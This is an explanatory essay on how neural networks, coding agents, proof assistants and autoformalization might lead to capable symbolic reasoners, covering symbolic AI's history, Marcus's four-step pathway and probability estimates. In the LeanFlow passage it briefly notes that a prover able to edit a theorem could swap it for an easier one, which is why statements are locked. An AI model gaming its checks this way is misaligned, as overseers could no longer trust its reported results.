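# How Current AI Systems Could Lead to Highly Capable Symbolic Reasoners

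## What a symbolic reasoner is and why earlier attempts stalled

A symbolic reasoner is a computer system that stores knowledge as explicit statements or programs and draws conclusions from them using stated rules. Given enough time, a person can read what the system contains and check the steps that led to an answer. From the mid-1950s until about the mid-1990s, most AI researchers expected machine intelligence to take this form.

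The leading AI systems of 2026 are instead neural networks, which store what they have learned as billions of numbers that nobody can read like a rulebook. There are several arguments that these networks will nevertheless lead to symbolic reasoners far stronger than any that people wrote by hand. The networks might translate human knowledge into formal language, find proofs that a machine can check, or write programs that do what the learned numbers do now. Researchers might also extract the algorithms inside a trained network as code. A pathway is an ordered list of steps that would lead from present AI systems to a highly capable symbolic reasoner.

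Researchers recorded fairly precisely why the earlier attempts stalled, so we can ask which of those obstacles a neural network removes.

### A deduction by hand

A symbol is a physical pattern, such as a mark on paper or a state of computer memory, that can stand for something and combine with other symbols into larger expressions. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds a collection of such expressions and has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them.

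A formal language has exact rules for what counts as a statement and what follows from it. English is looser. England has several rivers called the Ouse, and a sentence about "the Ouse" leaves the reader to work out which one it means. The author of a formal knowledge base gives each river its own name, and a very small one about Yorkshire could look like this:

```
Fact 1:  DrainsInto(Wharfe, Ouse)
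Fact 2:  DrainsInto(Ouse, Humber)
Rule:    for all x, y, z:
         if DrainsInto(x, y) and DrainsInto(y, z), then DrainsInto(x, z)
```

Suppose someone spills dye into the Wharfe and wants to know whether it will reach the Humber. Neither fact answers this directly. A rule of inference lets the reasoner add a new statement to the list when statements of a certain form are already on it. One rule lets the reasoner replace the variables in a "for all" statement with particular names. Replacing x with Wharfe, y with Ouse and z with Humber gives "if DrainsInto(Wharfe, Ouse) and DrainsInto(Ouse, Humber), then DrainsInto(Wharfe, Humber)". Another rule, modus ponens, lets the reasoner add the "then" part of a conditional once every condition in its "if" part is on the list. Both conditions are on the list as Facts 1 and 2, so the reasoner can add DrainsInto(Wharfe, Humber) and conclude that the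 dye will reach the Humber.

The procedure doesn't require knowing what a river is. The derivation still works if the names are replaced with A, B and C, because the rules of inference depend only on the shapes of the symbols. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) makes this part of the definition of a symbol system, and adds that the rules must themselves be explicit expressions in the system. A thermostat turns the furnace on below 70 degrees, and an observer can describe that as a rule, but the thermostat contains no statement of it. Harnad borrowed from Wittgenstein this distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with it.

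A reasoning method is sound if it never derives a false conclusion from true premises. The river deduction is sound. A method that concluded "x drains into y" whenever x and y both drain into the same river would be unsound, since the Wharfe and the Aire both drain into the Ouse but the Wharfe does not drain into the Aire. A sound method can still reach a false conclusion if a premise is false. If someone had typed that the Ouse drains into the Thames, the same steps would have led to the conclusion that the dye reaches London.

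A method is complete if it can derive everything that follows from the premises. If we add a third fact, that the Washburn drains into the Wharfe, a program that applies the rule only to the three given facts will find that the Washburn drains into the Ouse. The program is sound but incomplete, because it misses that the Washburn drains into the Humber, which takes a second round of applying the rule.

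A reasoner also has to find a derivation. The rule has three variables, so with three rivers there are 27 ways to fill them in, and only one of these yields anything from Facts 1 and 2. With a thousand rivers there are a billion ways. Search is the process of trying such possibilities until one gives the wanted result. Newell and Simon calculated that if each expression leads to B new ones, a search D steps deep has to deal with about B^D of them. Ten choices at each of ten steps already make ten billion. McCarthy (1984), in *Common Sense Reasoning*, complained that AI programs often confuse which inferences are correct with how to find the ones a problem needs. This distinction matters a lot for what neural networks can add, because a search strategy can be very unreliable without making the system unsound.

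### Why symbolic AI stalled

Newell and Simon stated researchers' hopes most boldly in their physical symbol system hypothesis. They proposed that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" meant that any large enough symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence, and "necessary" meant that anything generally intelligent, including people, would prove on analysis to be a symbol system. They offered this as an empirical claim that could be false. Their evidence was twenty years of working programs, simulations of how people solve problems, and the absence of any rival theory as specific as a program.

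That last piece of evidence is weaker now, because neural networks are a specific rival. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the networks must be manipulating symbols somewhere in their weights. But the pathways depend on a much weaker claim than the hypothesis, which is that some symbolic system can reason very well, whoever or whatever builds it. The decades of disappointing attempts tested only whether people could build such a system by hand.

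Search was the earliest obstacle. In the 1950s and early 1960s, mathematical logic seemed to offer a shortcut, because logicians had shown that first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", has complete proof methods. A computer running one would eventually prove anything provable, but it could take impractically long. Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of the field. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, Lighthill identified the "combinatorial explosion" as one general cause of the field's disappointments. He meant the rapid growth in the number of ways to combine the items in a knowledge base. In theorem proving, this growth cancelled out the gains from faster computers. British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade afterwards.

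McCarthy answered in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic, as the word is usually used, is a device for reducing it. He conceded that "some people were briefly over-optimistic" about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving. The disagreement is more about whether researchers had expected the explosion than about whether it occurred. Newell and Simon, who supported the field, also reported that the explosion kept crippling theorem provers, and that researchers working on them had resisted heuristics whose completeness they could not prove.

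A better sense of where to look reduces search. Chess programs of the time grew trees of up to a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Newell and Simon traced much of the masters' skill to about 50,000 stored patterns that suggest moves on sight. A new way of seeing the problem can reduce search even further. For example, if two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? Trying every arrangement would take what Newell and Simon called "heavenly patience". But every domino covers one black square and one white one, and the two missing corners have the same colour, so no covering exists. According to Newell and Simon, almost no one had explored how a program could come up with such an idea.

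Researchers turned to supplying the knowledge themselves. They built expert systems, programs that apply substantial knowledge of a narrow field, and these became the main commercial form of symbolic AI. The best-known industrial one was XCON, which worked out how to configure the computers that customers ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, DEC had first tried to write a conventional program to do this and failed. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy, saving an estimated $25 million a year.

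XCON was a success by any ordinary standard, but it was hard to maintain. It had 772 rules in 1980. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) put the figure at 6,200 after seven years of growth, with about half of them changing every year, or roughly 60 a week, for one company's products. The system was also getting harder to change, so DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986), which reviewed actual projects, suggested that the name "expert systems" had itself helped to inflate expectations. Cyc took entry by hand much further, trying to write down common sense in general. Richard Sutton's later "bitter lesson" is the pessimistic conclusion that general methods using more computing power tend to beat hand-built knowledge. A machine that could write rules with almost no human effort would reduce the work, but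 maybe by less than it first appears, because someone or something still has to notice that a rule has gone out of date and work out which of the other 6,199 the repair will affect.

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually could not recognise their own limits. His example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Used as intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists. Its variables covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. When a user entered cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy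 observed that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before that. MYCIN could fail this way even if all its rules worked correctly, because sound reasoning could not make up for a premise that nobody had thought to write down.

The remaining obstacle is tying symbols to the world. Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. A purely symbolic program is in the same position. DrainsInto(Wharfe, Ouse) means something to the person who typed it, but the program has only the shapes of the symbols. In the laboratory, this problem showed up as trouble with perception. Lighthill and colleagues describe robots that needed discouraging amounts of computer time to distinguish everyday objects of quite different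 shapes. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) illustrates the scale of the problem with a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels, which can take 2^256 different forms, about 10^77, too many for anyone to write a rule for each.

Harnad proposed a hybrid solution. Learned detectors would pick out categories such as "horse" from sensory input. The names of those categories would serve as the elementary symbols, which could then be combined into longer expressions of the form "an X is a Y that is Z". He named neural networks as a natural candidate for the detectors. Philosophers can still dispute whether a detector gives a symbol its meaning, but for engineering purposes, a network that reliably labels a photograph supplies a good part of what the robots of the 1970s lacked.

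### Language models, coding agents, proof assistants and solvers

A language model is a neural network trained on text. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for each token that could come next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. After training on trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any kind of text, including program code and formal logic. In a further stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the network again. Many models generate pages of intermediate work this way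 before the final answer, although nobody has written rules of inference for them.

A coding agent puts a language model in a loop. The model writes code, the computer runs it, the results and error messages go back to the model, and the model revises the code. The code is already symbolic in a modest way, because exact rules determine its behaviour from explicit text. Belle and Marcus count such tools as neurosymbolic, their term for systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbolic parts. They grant that people dispute whether a Python interpreter qualifies in the same sense as a logical solver.

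A proof assistant is software in which people or machines write statements and proofs formally, so that a small core program, the kernel, can accept or reject every step. In Lean, the main example today, the river deduction looks like this:

```
example (River : Type) (D : River → River → Prop)
    (wharfe ouse humber : River)
    (rule : ∀ x y z, D x y → D y z → D x z)
    (h1 : D wharfe ouse) (h2 : D ouse humber) :
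    D wharfe humber :=
  rule wharfe ouse humber h1 h2
```

Everything before the `:=` is the statement: the rule, the two facts (`h1` and `h2`) and, after the last colon, the conclusion. The final line is the proof, which applies the rule to the three names and the two facts. Lean rejects the proof if `h1` and `h2` are swapped.

A solver takes constraints and searches for values that satisfy all of them, or for a proof that no such values exist. To settle the question of the dye, a user would enter the facts, the rule and the denial of the conclusion, "the Wharfe does not drain into the Humber". The solver finds a contradiction, so the conclusion follows. On harder problems it may run out of time before reaching an answer, because the number of possibilities still explodes.

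Newell and Simon wrote that to state a problem is to specify a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. A proof assistant can serve as the test and a language model as the generator. Newell and Simon's own generators were poor. A language model is a far better one because it has learned many patterns that suggest what to try, and it can be wrong often because the proof assistant rejects bad proofs. The proof assistant also supplies a score for reinforcement learning that doesn't depend on how fluent the prose is. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that Belle and Marcus discuss, combines a language model with a search through formal proofs in Lean. By late 2026, language models had written machine-checked proofs of problems open for decades. In Logic-LM, a 2023 system that Belle and Marcus also describe, the language model instead translates a question into logical formulas, and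 a symbolic program computes the answer.

Errors in translating a sentence into a formal statement can go unnoticed. If a model translates "the Wharfe flows into the Ouse" as DrainsInto(Ouse, Wharfe), with the rivers reversed, Lean will check deductions from that statement just as it would from the correct one. No kernel can certify that a translation is faithful, meaning that the formal statement has the same meaning as the original sentence.

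### Three end points

People who predict a highly capable symbolic reasoner can mean quite different machines. Evidence for one kind is often weak evidence for another, so each kind needs its own name and test.

In a network plus checker, the neural network remains a permanent part of the system. It proposes statements, proofs or plans, and a symbolic checker accepts or rejects them. To count as highly capable, such a system should match or beat leading specialists, given equal time, on problems from several fields, written in ordinary language after its training ended. Unanswered problems have to count as failures, or the system could earn a perfect record by attempting only the easy ones. Independent experts also have to judge whether the formal statements are faithful to the original problems, because the checker doesn't test this. A system with thousands of accepted proofs would not pass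 if a fifth of them proved something other than what the user asked.

A standalone program is a different achievement, because the finished reasoner consists of explicit code or logic and the network is used only to build it. This can be tested by disconnecting the network, running the program on a year of new cases, and comparing its answers with those of specialists and of the network that wrote it. The main measure is how often someone has to reconnect the network to repair the rules. XCON, with half its rules changing every year, provides a rough benchmark. MYCIN would have needed such a repair to handle Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after the program was finished. If the network is needed for every unfamiliar case, the system is really a network plus checker. Printing the network's weights as one enormous formula would pass the test but should not count,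 so a person should also be able to find the statements behind a given conclusion, change one of them, and predict what else will change.

The remaining possibility is a network that reasons in its weights, doing logic reliably without a solver or proof assistant. The hard part is staying reliable over long deductions. If each step is correct with probability p, and errors are independent, all n steps of a deduction are correct with probability p^n. At 99% per step, a hundred-step deduction is correct about 37% of the time. To complete a thousand-step deduction correctly 99% of the time, the network can get only about one step in 100,000 wrong, unless it can catch and correct its own mistakes. A test would therefore lengthen the deductions until accuracy falls, using invented names so that the network can't rely on memory of its training text. A highly capable network would stay accurate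 on deductions well beyond the length that careful people can manage.

Belle and Marcus doubt that a network can become a symbolic reasoner. They argue that substituting variables and chaining relations, as in the river rule, are hallmarks of logic, and that a solver separate from the language model is therefore "unavoidable". The studies they cite date from 2022 to 2025, and models have improved so much since then that those failures are weak evidence about current ones. But better scores wouldn't show that a network is a symbolic reasoner, because it could pass every test of this kind and still, like Harnad's thermostat, behave in accordance with rules without following them. To find out whether it follows the rules of logic, someone would have to examine its internal workings.

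## Laying out a pathway and estimating its chances

People usually describe a pathway as a story, which is hard to argue with because it leaves out most of what has to happen between one stage and the next. In one such story, language models are getting good at formal mathematics, so before long they will translate the rest of human knowledge into formal language, and computers will reason over all of it.

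To be testable, a pathway should specify five things for each step: the capability it starts from, the new capability it adds, the mechanism that should produce it, the constraint that makes this difficult, and an observation that would show that the step had failed. For example, one step might be translating published mathematics into formal proofs. At the start, a language model can formalise many proofs while an expert corrects it. The new capability is to do this for any published proof without the expert. The mechanism might be reinforcement learning that rewards translations the proof assistant accepts. The constraint is that the proof assistant can't check whether a translation is faithful to the original.

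The observation needs a date, because without one a forecaster whose prediction hasn't come true can always ask for more time. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024), a public bet between the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, lists tasks that AI might manage by then, including converting arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a machine can verify. If models still can't do this for a random sample of published proofs at the end of 2027, the step has failed on that timetable.

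### Marcus's four steps

*The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) proposed a pathway that is now old enough to compare with what has happened since. Its goal was "robust artificial intelligence", which can apply what it knows to a wide range of problems about as reliably as an ordinary adult. The proposed system is closest to a network plus checker, because Marcus wanted learning and symbolic parts to work together in the finished system.

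Marcus proposed developing hybrid architectures first, then large-scale knowledge, then reasoning, and finally cognitive models. A cognitive model is a running record of a particular situation, including which people and objects are present, what has happened, and who knows about it. Marcus stated few signs of failure, so most of the last column below is a reconstruction.

| Step | Starting capability in 2020 | New capability | Mechanism | Constraint | Sign of failure |
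|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid architecture | Networks learn from data but often misapply rules to unfamiliar cases | Learning combined with exact operations on variables | Join networks to symbolic programs | Operations on variables do not learn by themselves | Hybrids do no better than networks alone on unfamiliar cases |
| Large-scale knowledge | Cyc's hand-written rules; GPT-2's unreliable associations | A large, growing store of abstract and causal knowledge | Build in frameworks for time, space and causality; learn the rest | People seldom write common sense down | People still have to write or repair most entries |
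| Reasoning | Cyc draws subtle conclusions from problems that people have prepared | Fast inference from broad, incomplete knowledge | Inference engines, possibly part neural | The number of possible inferences explodes | Adding knowledge makes answers slower or worse |
| Cognitive models | People encode each story by hand | Software builds and updates the record from text or video | Combine the other three steps | Several models often fit the same input | Records of new stories contain errors a child would notice |

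Marcus's argument for the hybrid step starts with a small experiment. He trained a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, to output the same binary number it received, using only even numbers as examples. People who see a few examples conclude that the output always equals the input, but when given 1111, the network typically produced 1110 because the last digit had always been 0 in training. Adding layers did not help. By contrast, a program containing the line "return x" gives the right answer for every x.

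For the later steps, Marcus relied mostly on the failures of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. When told that six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, GPT-2 gave the number of frogs as seventeen. He took such errors to show that GPT-2 kept no record of the situation it was describing. Cyc, by contrast, could draw sophisticated conclusions about who believed what in *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after people had translated the plot into logic.

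Marcus's central claim was that AI would not become robust without something like these steps, but he did not claim that they would be enough, even together. Necessity and sufficiency are worth separating in any pathway because different evidence bears on each. A system that became robust without one of the steps would refute the claim that the step is necessary. If a system had all four and still failed, that would show only that they are insufficient, which Marcus had allowed for.

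### What happened to the four steps

The hybrid step is complete. Marcus declared in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026) that it had "already come to pass" and that the other three steps would follow. His main evidence was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose leaked source code included a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, much of it a large if-then conditional. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because ordinary commercial software is full of conditionals and the leak doesn't show how much these ones contribute to the agent's performance. Someone would have to remove them and measure the difference. The agent's ability to run the code it writes is a better example of a hybrid, and it is easier to test because it can be switched off. Marcus had also counted Google Search and AlphaGo as hybrids in 2020, so if any working hybrid counts, the step was complete before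 he proposed it.

Developers of language models bypassed the knowledge step. No leading system relies on a large store of explicit common sense with built-in frameworks for space, time and causality. Instead, developers trained much larger networks on much more text, then trained them further by reinforcement learning, and the resulting models handle the frog example easily. Marcus had compared waiting for reasoning and cognitive models to emerge from ever larger training corpora to "waiting for a miracle". That was too pessimistic, though developers changed more than the amount of text. Knowledge stored in weights may be good enough if the goal is a network plus checker. But almost all of the knowledge step remains if the goal is a standalone program, because disconnecting the network would also remove the knowledge stored in it.

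AI reasoning has advanced a long way through a different mechanism from the one Marcus described. In March 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that the language model Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026). Knuth called this a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction" and said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. The model did not need a Cyc-like knowledge base. AI systems have yet to show the same reliability on questions about everyday events and human motives, where there is often no proof to check.

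Current AI systems already have some ability to build cognitive models. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, the player has to discover the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) discusses the test organisers' finding that OpenAI's model wrote itself a compact symbolic description of each environment, recording things like the current level and the lengths of its mechanisms. The model scored 63%, or 99% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. Marcus found this "extraordinarily vindicating", but said the key question was how robust the ability is. A fair way to test that would be his 2020 suggestion of giving a system plot summaries and seeing whether it can build models detailed enough for a separate reasoner to use.

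Astra's result also calls the order of the steps into question. Marcus conjectured that no system could build rich cognitive models automatically without a hybrid architecture, rich prior knowledge and sophisticated reasoning. If knowledge in a network's weights counts as rich prior knowledge, the conjecture is consistent with the result but no longer gives much reason to build an explicit store of knowledge. If it doesn't count, Astra is at least a partial counterexample.

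### Three ways to fail

A step in a pathway may be impossible. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it follows from given premises, so a pathway that requires such a program cannot succeed. Such proofs are rare, and more often the evidence against a step is that performance stays flat when researchers add data, computing power or layers, as happened with Marcus's perceptron. This evidence counts against the mechanism tested but doesn't rule out others.

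A step may be possible but take too much work to be worthwhile. Cyc took thousands of person-years, according to Marcus, and now holds more than 25 million axioms, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* Each new axiom added something, but never enough to justify the labour. Such a failure can be temporary, because a task can come to need less work. The argument that AI agents will write rules and policies as code depends on the agents greatly reducing this kind of labour.

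A low cost isn't enough, though, if another method reaches the goal first. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a program with no neural network that solves puzzles by searching for short programs that fit the examples. It solved 13.33% of a public set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the same series, at $0.000035 per puzzle. That is very cheap, but leading language models score far higher, so most people who just want the puzzles solved will use those. Combined with a neural solver, the program reached 31.53% on a contest leaderboard, and Case and Danger report that the combination beat either part alone. A method that doesn't reach the goal first may therefore still be useful as a component. People may also return to it if they want something the leading method lacks, such as reasoning they can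 read.

Critics of hybrids expect different kinds of failure. The Scientific American article quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, as calling neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning, which is close to claiming that hybrids are impossible. Sutton told its reporter that the bitter lesson still applies, and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", which is closer to predicting that hybrids will be overtaken. His objection is weaker against symbolic parts that a machine writes, since more computing power can produce more of these too.

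### Multiplying the steps

If a pathway has five independent steps, each with a 0.8 probability of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. A pathway can therefore be more likely to fail than succeed even when each step is likely to succeed. If there is a second, independent pathway with the same chance of success, the probability that both fail is 0.67 × 0.67, or about 0.45, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.55.

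In practice, steps and routes are seldom independent. Computer scientist Christian Szegedy describes a route in which machines learn to reason by translating mathematics into formal language. In Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's route, AI extracts the algorithms in trained networks as code. Both routes require machines that are good at finding proofs, so progress on proof search would help both.

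To see what this does to the numbers, suppose there is an even chance that training methods keep improving quickly. If they do, each step has a probability of 0.95, and if they don't, 0.65. Each step still has an overall probability of 0.8, but the chance that all five succeed is now

(0.95^5 + 0.65^5) / 2 ≈ 0.44.

Correlation makes the single route more likely to work but a backup less useful. A second route of the same kind raises the total probability to about 0.58, a gain of 14 percentage points instead of the 22 it would add without correlation, because the two routes tend to fail together. One route's probability could be as high as 0.8, if all five steps succeed or fail together, or as low as zero, if a shared budget only ever covers four of them.

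A forecaster can avoid assuming that the steps are independent by estimating each step's probability given that all the earlier ones have succeeded. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability of the whole pathway.

Leaving out necessary steps makes the estimate too high. If the list omits two more steps at 0.8 each, the true figure is 0.21 instead of 0.33. Marcus allowed that his four steps might not be enough, so a forecaster also needs the probability that a system with all four would be robust. XCON suggests another step that is easy to forget, keeping the rules up to date. But a longer list can also make the estimate too low. If someone splits a 0.8 step into two equally difficult parts, each part should get about 0.89, and giving each 0.8 lowers the total for no good reason.

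Alternatives that the pathway doesn't list raise the chance of reaching the goal above 0.33, which is only the chance that the route works as written. If some other method has a 0.3 chance of reaching the goal when this route fails, the total is 0.53. Workarounds for single steps raise the total even more in this example. If each failed step has a 0.5 chance of being replaced by one that works, each step's probability rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and the route's probability rises to 0.59.

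Someone who gave each of Marcus's four steps an even chance in 2020 would have calculated about a 6% chance of all four happening. That may have been a reasonable estimate for the steps as he described them, but it would have been a very bad forecast of whether AI would be solving Knuth's problems by 2026.

### What a survey of researchers can add

The 0.8 probabilities above are invented, and nobody has measured probabilities for a real pathway. A survey of experts is an imperfect substitute. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, surveyed 475 people for its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). About 67% listed academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

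Scientific American reported that the survey asked whether neural networks alone would be enough to reach human-level intelligence, and that the vast majority said no. In AAAI's report, however, the question was whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence, and 76% thought this "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Someone could give that answer and still expect a new kind of neural network to succeed with no symbolic part. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* gives the figure as 76% of all 475 respondents, but they could choose which topics to answer questions on, so the 76% is probably of a smaller group.

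Participants also estimated the minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques required for human-level reasoning. According to AAAI, 61.8% put it at 50% or more, including 24.8% who put it at 75% or more, while 38.2% put it at 25% or less. Slightly over 55% of the sample chose to answer questions on reasoning, so the 61.8% represents roughly 160 people, about a third of everyone surveyed. People with a special interest in reasoning were probably more likely to answer.

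The percentage is also ambiguous. Half of a system could mean half its code, half its computing time or half its decisions, and Claude Code would get very different scores on each. No answers fell between 25% and 50%, which suggests respondents picked from fixed options. If so, 37% of them picked 50%, a natural choice for someone with no definite view.

The survey is decent evidence that many researchers in early 2025 doubted that scaling would be enough and expected symbolic methods to matter. It provides little evidence about whether they were right, and Knuth's change of mind a year later shows how quickly an expert's opinion can go out of date. A more useful survey would ask for the probability of each step by a stated date, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded, so that someone could later score the answers.

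## Translating ordinary language into formal statements

People have recorded most of what they know in ordinary language, and a symbolic reasoner can't use any of it until someone translates it into formal statements. Cyc's builders did this by hand, while in autoformalization a machine does it. Most work on autoformalization so far has been on mathematics, where sentences are unusually precise.

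### Szegedy's loop

Christian Szegedy, then at Google, argued in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that autoformalization could lead to a general reasoner. A theorem prover that learns by trial and error needs a large supply of formally stated problems to practise on, and people had formalised only a tiny part of mathematics. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, had alone taken more than 20 person-years. A prover could make up its own problems, but nobody knows how to program it to favour interesting ones, and Szegedy warned in a July 2019 draft that the result would resemble "alien mathematics". Autoformalization could instead supply problems from textbooks and papers, which are full of ones that people already care about.

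The loop then runs like this:

1. A translator turns statements from textbooks and papers into formal ones, badly at first.
2. A prover tries to prove them, a proof assistant checks the attempts, and the prover trains on the successful ones.
3. The better prover helps the translator. It can fill larger gaps in informal arguments, and it can weed out bad translations, because a published theorem is probably true and a candidate that the prover refutes is probably wrong. The translator trains on the sentences and formal statements that survive.
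4. The better translator supplies more and harder problems, and the cycle repeats across mathematics.
5. Reasoning about anything precisely stated is mathematical reasoning, so the finished system can reason about any field that has been made precise.

The draft predicted that machines would surpass people in general reasoning within a decade, so by about 2029.

The weakest part of the loop is using the prover to help the translator, because proving a statement doesn't show that it was translated faithfully. Szegedy warned that if the filter is too loose, the system will train on its own mistranslations and get steadily worse. He also worried that the initial translator might be too weak to start the loop, that the system might get stuck on statements it could never verify, and that it might master one field without ever moving on to another.

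He thought direct translation "brittle, hard to engineer and unlikely to work", so he proposed an indirect method. One network would turn each formal statement into a list of numbers, with similar statements getting similar lists. A second would take a picture of a page and predict the list for the correct translation. The prover would then work forward from known theorems towards that target, so any statement it found near the target would already be proved.

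The large projects of 2026 translate directly anyway. Language models trained on huge amounts of text and code turned out to translate well enough to start with. This removed one of Szegedy's worries, but the risk of accepting mistranslations remains.

### From a sentence to a checked statement

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A language model asked to state this in Lean might produce several candidates:

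```
A:  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n = z^n → Impossible
B:  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
C:  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, x > 0 → y > 0 → z > 0 → n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
D:  ∀ x y z : ℕ, x > 0 → y > 0 → z > 0 → x^4 + y^4 ≠ z^4
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", ℕ is Lean's type of natural numbers, and an arrow means "implies". Lean first type-checks each candidate, which means checking that every name is defined and that the parts fit together. It rejects A because nobody has defined `Impossible`. It accepts the other three, since a statement doesn't have to be true to be well formed.

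B is essentially the example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so B is false. A prover that looks for counterexamples will find the mistake almost immediately.

D is more dangerous because it is true but covers only n = 4, a case that Fermat could prove himself. A prover will succeed, Lean will accept the proof, and Lean's output will not show that most of the theorem is missing. Trying to prove a mistranslation can expose it if it is false, but gives little protection if it is true and weaker than the original theorem.

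The candidates therefore have to be compared with the original sentence. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala et al., 2025) distinguishes an equivalence criterion, which defines when the two mean the same thing, from a validation criterion, which is a test that a computer can run in its place. Type-checking is a weak validation criterion. A stronger one is to have another model translate the candidate back into English without seeing the original. D would come back as a claim about fourth powers, although someone still has to judge whether the two English sentences agree. Szegedy suggested rejecting any candidate that the prover can prove without the earlier results used in the paper being translated, because it is probably too easy.

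If an expert has already written a correct translation, a program can compare the candidate with it. Requiring identical text would be too strict. For example, the condition z > 0 in C is redundant because the sum of two positive numbers is never zero, so a version without it is just as faithful. Checking whether each statement implies the other can be far too lenient, because any two theorems imply each other. A strong enough prover could show that Fermat's Last Theorem is "equivalent" to 1 + 1 = 2, so a useful checker has to limit how much reasoning it does.

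When a check fails, the model receives the error message, counterexample or objection and redrafts the statement. In *LeanFlow* (2026), by Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, a reviewer model approves each statement or sends it back. The software locks the approved statements before the search for proofs begins, because a prover that can edit a theorem can replace it with one that is easier to prove.

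Sometimes a sentence doesn't determine which candidate formal statement is right. Ma (2026), in *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements*, lists six possible formal readings of a single integral sign, which a lecturer would expect students to choose between from context. An older solution, described in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), is to have people write in a restricted English with a formal grammar. This requires authors to do the work as they write, so it doesn't help with existing books.

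### What large translations cost

In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Wu, Jiang and colleagues gave the model Codex a single prompt containing a few competition problems with translations for the proof assistant Isabelle, followed by a new problem to translate. Of the 150 translations they checked by hand, 38 were perfect. The most common fault was failing to connect an informal idea with its formal counterpart. For instance, Codex wrote `linear f` as though Isabelle already had a definition by that name.

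The team then had a prover attempt machine-translated problems and train on the proofs it found. The prover's success rate on a standard set of competition problems rose from 29.6% to 35.2%. This worked even though Codex mistranslated most problems in the sample, because a prover can learn from any correct proof, even if the statement it proves is a mistranslation. A translator trained on the same material would learn the mistranslations. The experiment supports the half of Szegedy's loop in which translation improves the prover, but it doesn't test the other half.

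By January 2026, one person with a subscription could formalise much of a textbook. In *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, Urban (2026) set a coding agent, mostly running ChatGPT 5.2, to formalise a 241-page topology text in the proof assistant Megalodon. Whenever the screen stayed unchanged for 60 seconds, a script sent the same short prompt, telling the agent to follow a file of rules and keep working. Urban estimates that the script did this 1,000 to 2,000 times. In two weeks the agent wrote about 130,000 lines, including a proof of the Tietze extension theorem that ran to more than 10,000 lines. Urban paid about $100 for half a month's subscription, but the computing may have been worth much more, since a usage-pricing tool gave readings as high as $2,576.

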